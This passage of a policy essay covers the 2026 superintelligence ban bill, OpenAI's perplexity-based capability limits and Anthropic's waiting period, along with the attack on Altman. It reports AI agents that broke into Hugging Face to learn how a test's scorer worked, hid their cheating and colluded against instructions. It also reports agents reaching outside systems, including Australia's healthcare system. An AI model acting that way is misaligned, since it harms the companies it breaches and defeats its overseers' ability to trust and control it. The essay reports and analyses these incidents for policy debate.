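Altman at first connected the attack with a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. Moreno-Gama had been posting about extinction since at least January, so the newly published profile probably explains little about the attack.

If the suspect did what prosecutors allege, his writings are good evidence that fear of extinction determined whom he attacked, but weaker evidence that it made him violent. A man in acute psychosis might have fixed on a different enemy if he had never heard of superintelligence, in which case the warnings affected only his choice of target. PauseAI's server may have influenced him, or he may have joined it because he was already afraid. Mowshowitz raises this question and leaves it open. Police also considered whether he had help, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential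 Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

Mowshowitz points out that threats and violence against American public figures of both parties have increased in recent years, a rise that must have causes unrelated to AI. The response to the attack that most frightened him was in an Instagram comment section, where members of the general public cheered it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

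The share of Americans who expressed the suspect's fear in the 2023 poll amounts to more than 100 million adults, so the belief alone is almost useless for predicting who will attack someone. The people who spread it may still share the blame, since a message that reaches 100 million people and moves one in 10 million to violence would produce ten attackers. To find out whether the warnings have this effect, researchers would have to compare people who heard them with similar people who did not, and a single prosecution doesn't provide that comparison.

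### Whether the warnings should stop

If it were wrong to spread an alarming belief whenever a listener might turn violent, scientists could not describe a severe epidemic or the risk of nuclear war, and opponents of abortion could not say that it kills children. The same rule would apply to the other side of the AI debate. Mowshowitz quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI companies, as saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

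How one frightened listener reacts doesn't affect whether the danger from AI is real, and if it is real, the public needs to know. A critic who thinks the warnings are false should argue that directly, because the objection doesn't depend on anyone having thrown a firebomb.

Speakers can still choose their words with more care. Mowshowitz thinks a few people on his own side come close to encouraging violence. He asks them to stop calling AI developers evil or murderers, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they believe these things are true. Campaigners would lose very little by doing this, because they can explain why a system is dangerous without abusing the people who build it. But careful wording doesn't remove the problem entirely, because anyone who accepts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can conclude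 that certain named executives are about to kill everyone, even if no campaigner calls them murderers.

PauseAI instead concludes that people with legitimate fears need peaceful ways to act on them, or more of them may act alone. This is plausible, though it also favors PauseAI, which offers such ways to act. Moreno-Gama had access to the group's server for two years and received a warning there. By the group's account, he never took part in its petitions or public campaigns, so his case doesn't show whether taking part would have made a difference.

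## Bills to ban superintelligence and limits proposed by companies, autumn 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed making it a crime to build superintelligence. On November 30, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan to limit their own industry. No leading laboratory had paused when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023.

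### What changed over the summer

In July, AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes over a thousand agents hacking the firm to find answers for their assignment. A more careful account by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), counted about 700 attackers among some 1,200 agents and judged that the attack mainly served to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating instructions. Until then, people who warned that AI systems might work together against their operators had relied mostly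 on theory and laboratory tests. Sanders cited this attack on a real company when he announced his bill.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, by agreement or law, without stopping it for good. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

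OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, connects the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

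Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to the sponsors' summary. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

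The wording about human performance is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system would only have to equal people, and only in many fields rather than nearly all. It is unclear from the summary which people the system would have to equal. A model that can write programs, answer legal questions and solve mathematical problems might already be illegal if the standard is an average adult, but the ban might affect nothing for years if the standard is the best expert in each field. The new regulator or a court would have to choose, and a company that guessed wrong could face severe penalties.

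The wording about disempowerment is as hard to test safely as the definition in MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI relied instead on counts of chips and operations, while Sanders and Casar add a list of warning signs. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that adds the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

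Researchers can test for these abilities, but deception is a poor criterion for a ban because even an ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. Read literally, the ban could apply to most chatbots people use today, although Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A narrower rule might cover only systems that deceive their own operators without being told to. That rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face agents too.

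The pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

A pause that ends with an event rather than on a set date can be short or very long. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it was assembled largely from existing agencies, and a department of AI would have to hire many of its experts. Writing the rules could take even longer. Officials who disliked the law could prolong the pause by doing nothing, or end it quickly by issuing rules that required very little.

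The penalties in Sanders's proposal are close to those in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, which went up to 25 years in prison. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* quotes Sanders's office as saying individuals would face up to 20 years, similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The proposed agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That power would be useful against a system that met the proposal's broad definition but remained under control, but if Yudkowsky is right about what a true superintelligence would do, no agency could destroy one.

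American law alone can't keep the rest of the world from building superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere. A later Congress could repeal the domestic ban with a majority vote and the president's signature, but a permanent worldwide ban would be much harder to undo. The worldwide ban would also lack the October 2025 statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, so a long-termist who fears permanent stagnation has good reason to prefer the statement.

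### OpenAI's limits

On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit.

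Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. This is a stronger reason for a limit than most supporters of a pause give. Many of those supporters would let development resume once researchers had solved alignment, but Altman and Brockman would still want a limit after that. They think society should decide how high to set it.

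The criteria for passing the first threshold would concern monitoring, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. The company favors using perplexity, along with other tests, to measure progress toward each threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

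log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of *L* means the model gave the correct token a probability of *e*⁻ᴸ on average (the geometric mean). Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so this score could help rival companies compare their models and agree on where to stop. The scores in the table come from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the percentages follow from the formula.

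| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| Models expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The last row is the best argument for a limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in that range, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI research could rapidly produce many better training methods as early as 2027. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the tools now used to read a model's written reasoning.

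Unlike a compute cap, a limit on the score could remain unchanged as training methods improved. A developer could also track the score during training and stop before it reached the limit.

But the score leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years. Either the limit would have to become stricter as other methods improved, as a compute cap would, or the proposal would have to rely mainly on the accompanying tests.

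Mint's *Explained* lists three more difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that score, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

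Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it. The educational technologist Stephen Downes concluded that this was a fancy way of saying there were no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). He is right about the plan as it stands, since a company that judges its own safeguards can approve its own next step. The plan would set a real limit if an outside body chose the number and assessed the safeguards.

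OpenAI had been more definite about enforcement in May 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much AI capabilities could grow each year. It also suggested that an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually have to inspect the most powerful projects.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI's plan appeared. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that companies must meet before making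 their models more capable.

In June, Amodei had compared powerful AI to airplanes and asked for binding tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the November outline, a company would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, not only before selling it. This is a sensible change, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's own test.

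The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei doesn't think a model can yet build its successor without human help, but says one may soon be able to. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training, during which a company could study a new frontier model but not use it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

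Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait longer if its progress is unsatisfactory in January.

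Researchers can continue to improve existing models and prepare the next one during the delay, so the people who described it as a halt to Anthropic's most advanced work greatly overstated it.

The LessWrong post *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate how much time a waiting period would gain. In a simpler calculation, each new generation of AI would wait the full period, so six generations would add 84 days of delay under a 14-day rule and 360 days under a 60-day rule.

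| Wait after each new model | Six full waits, added up | Delay to superintelligence in Gould and Bostock's model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |

Their delays are much shorter because the company continues its research during the wait, using its previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The exact figures depend on a forecast of very rapid self-improvement that many researchers reject, but the same reasoning would apply under slower forecasts. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about four months, so most of the time would have to come from the other parts of his plan. The safety standards could provide it if legislators made them strict enough to hold a company back until it met them.

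Olle Häggström, who devised the doomsday weapon example in 2016, considers the offer hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 and repeated his advice: "You need to stop the car!" (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

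Slowing down helps if developers can detect danger early enough to stop, which Amodei's tests and embedded evaluators are meant to let them do. OpenAI's observation that models become harder to monitor as they improve supports Häggström, because it suggests that danger is getting harder to detect. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he leaves that judgment to a company with a great deal to lose by stopping.

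### Four plans side by side

The bill and the company plans differ most in who can force a developer to stop.

| Measure | What it would restrict | Who decides | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Congress, then courts and the new department | No set end |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of other advanced AI | The new department | When the department is running and has issued safety rules |
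| OpenAI's limits | Models beyond agreed levels of ability | Not specified | As safeguards improve |
| Amodei's proposed law | Unsafe frontier models, and immediate use of a new model in AI research | Government or independent testers | After tests, or after 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own wait | Use of its newest model to improve later ones | Anthropic | After 14 days |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to Amodei: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei agrees that voluntary action won't be enough and has promised to make legislation a priority. Casar and Amodei disagree about whether the law should prohibit superintelligence or supervise the companies trying to build it.

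### Competition and the White House

According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and they are seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. A company that waits alone can therefore lose its position quickly. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

An American law would make every American company wait, but it wouldn't bind China. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay American developers by 126 days. If Chinese developers lost no time, a six-month American lead would shrink to about two months, and a one-year lead to about eight. Amodei's plan could therefore preserve a smaller lead. Sanders and Casar's pause would probably eliminate a six-month lead if the new department took a year to write its rules, and a permanent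 ban only in the United States would eliminate any lead. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

As with the draft treaties, the strength of this objection depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Even if nobody could control it, an American ban would keep people safe for long only if China cooperated. Sanders urged President Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits, including a ban on superintelligence.

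At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). His administration has also agreed with China to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

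None of this lets a regulator refuse permission to train a model. Unless Trump changed his mind, both the ban and Amodei's mandatory tests would need a two-thirds majority in each house of Congress to overcome a veto. Not all supporters of a milder law have accepted the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked Trump and Xi for an enforceable agreement to end the race.

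### Suspicion of the companies

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives his two objections. He argues that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out, because they can afford the lawyers needed to shape and follow them. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

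The objection about newcomers applies better to some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments and audits impose costs that a rich company can bear more easily, as licenses would have done under the 2024 model bill. But the waiting period gives rivals who are behind extra time to catch up, because only a developer that advances the frontier has to wait. That would be an odd rule for Amodei to propose if he mainly wanted to protect Anthropic's position.

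His objection about officials is harder to answer. A regulator that can block or delay any frontier model could favor the president's friends or punish his critics. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger but not remove it. Sanders and Casar's new department would have the same power over any company that wanted to release an advanced system.

Anthropic also had to consider its investors, having first sold shares to the public earlier in November at $83 each. On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, the shares rose about 8 percent from their previous price in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to cost the company much. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and argues that common standards would keep careful companies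 from falling behind. Such standards would serve OpenAI's interests, but its argument is also a good reason to apply them to every company.

Mowshowitz makes a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei has long argued that a company at the front can encourage its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz's objection, which doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity, is that staying at the front also encourages everyone to race toward superintelligence, and that even the industry's best practices are still woefully inadequate.

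### The reasons supporters give

On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He spoke about lost jobs, privacy, children's well-being and the health of democracy before turning to extinction. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Extinction that soon would probably kill most people alive today. None of these concerns depends on a view about how many people will exist in the distant future.

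Sanders also listed recent failures in air travel, banking and email, and a long outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. These failures support his case only to the extent that AI caused them. His report that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's healthcare system is more relevant. He attributed the report to the Australian prime minister and called the break-in the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government.

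He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a reasonable attitude to a danger that could kill everyone, but a ban could also harm people whom advanced AI might have cured. Amodei makes this argument against a halt. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. Amodei and Sanders disagree about the policy, but both argue mainly from what will happen to people alive today.

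OpenAI's appeal to humanity's control over its future is closer to long-termism because it also concerns later generations. But Altman and Brockman don't count those generations or treat their number as a reason to override the interests of people alive today. Someone who cared only about keeping control of her own life and her country's government could support the same limits. Opposition to data centers has made unlikely allies of Sanders and Steve Bannon, neither of whom has much in common with the Oxford philosophers who developed long-termism.

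Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, when a new Congress begins.

### What surveys show

Surveys since 2023 have found majority support for a pause on AI development, but the size of the majority varies with the question. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, then asked whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 percent did. That spring, the research group Rethink Priorities, which has ties to effective altruism, used more neutral wording with about 2,400 Americans and found 51 percent in favor of a pause on AI research and 25 percent against. Mentioning the technology leaders may have raised support in the YouGov survey, since people often defer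 to experts on an unfamiliar subject.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Someone who held the first view might support OpenAI's limits or a temporary pause and still reject Sanders and Casar's permanent ban.

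The figures that Sanders and the press cited in late 2026 are a less direct measure of opinion about superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans were against having AI data centers built near them, and almost half of all respondents were strongly against it. In the November elections, voters also approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers. A person might vote for such a measure because of noise, water use or electricity prices without having any opinion about superintelligence.

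In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders also cited a finding that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. Both results suggest that the public would be receptive to a strict law, but a respondent who gave either answer could favor anything from mandatory testing to a permanent ban. To learn which policy people prefer, a pollster would have to describe the bans and limits and their likely drawbacks, including slower medical progress and the risk of losing ground to China.
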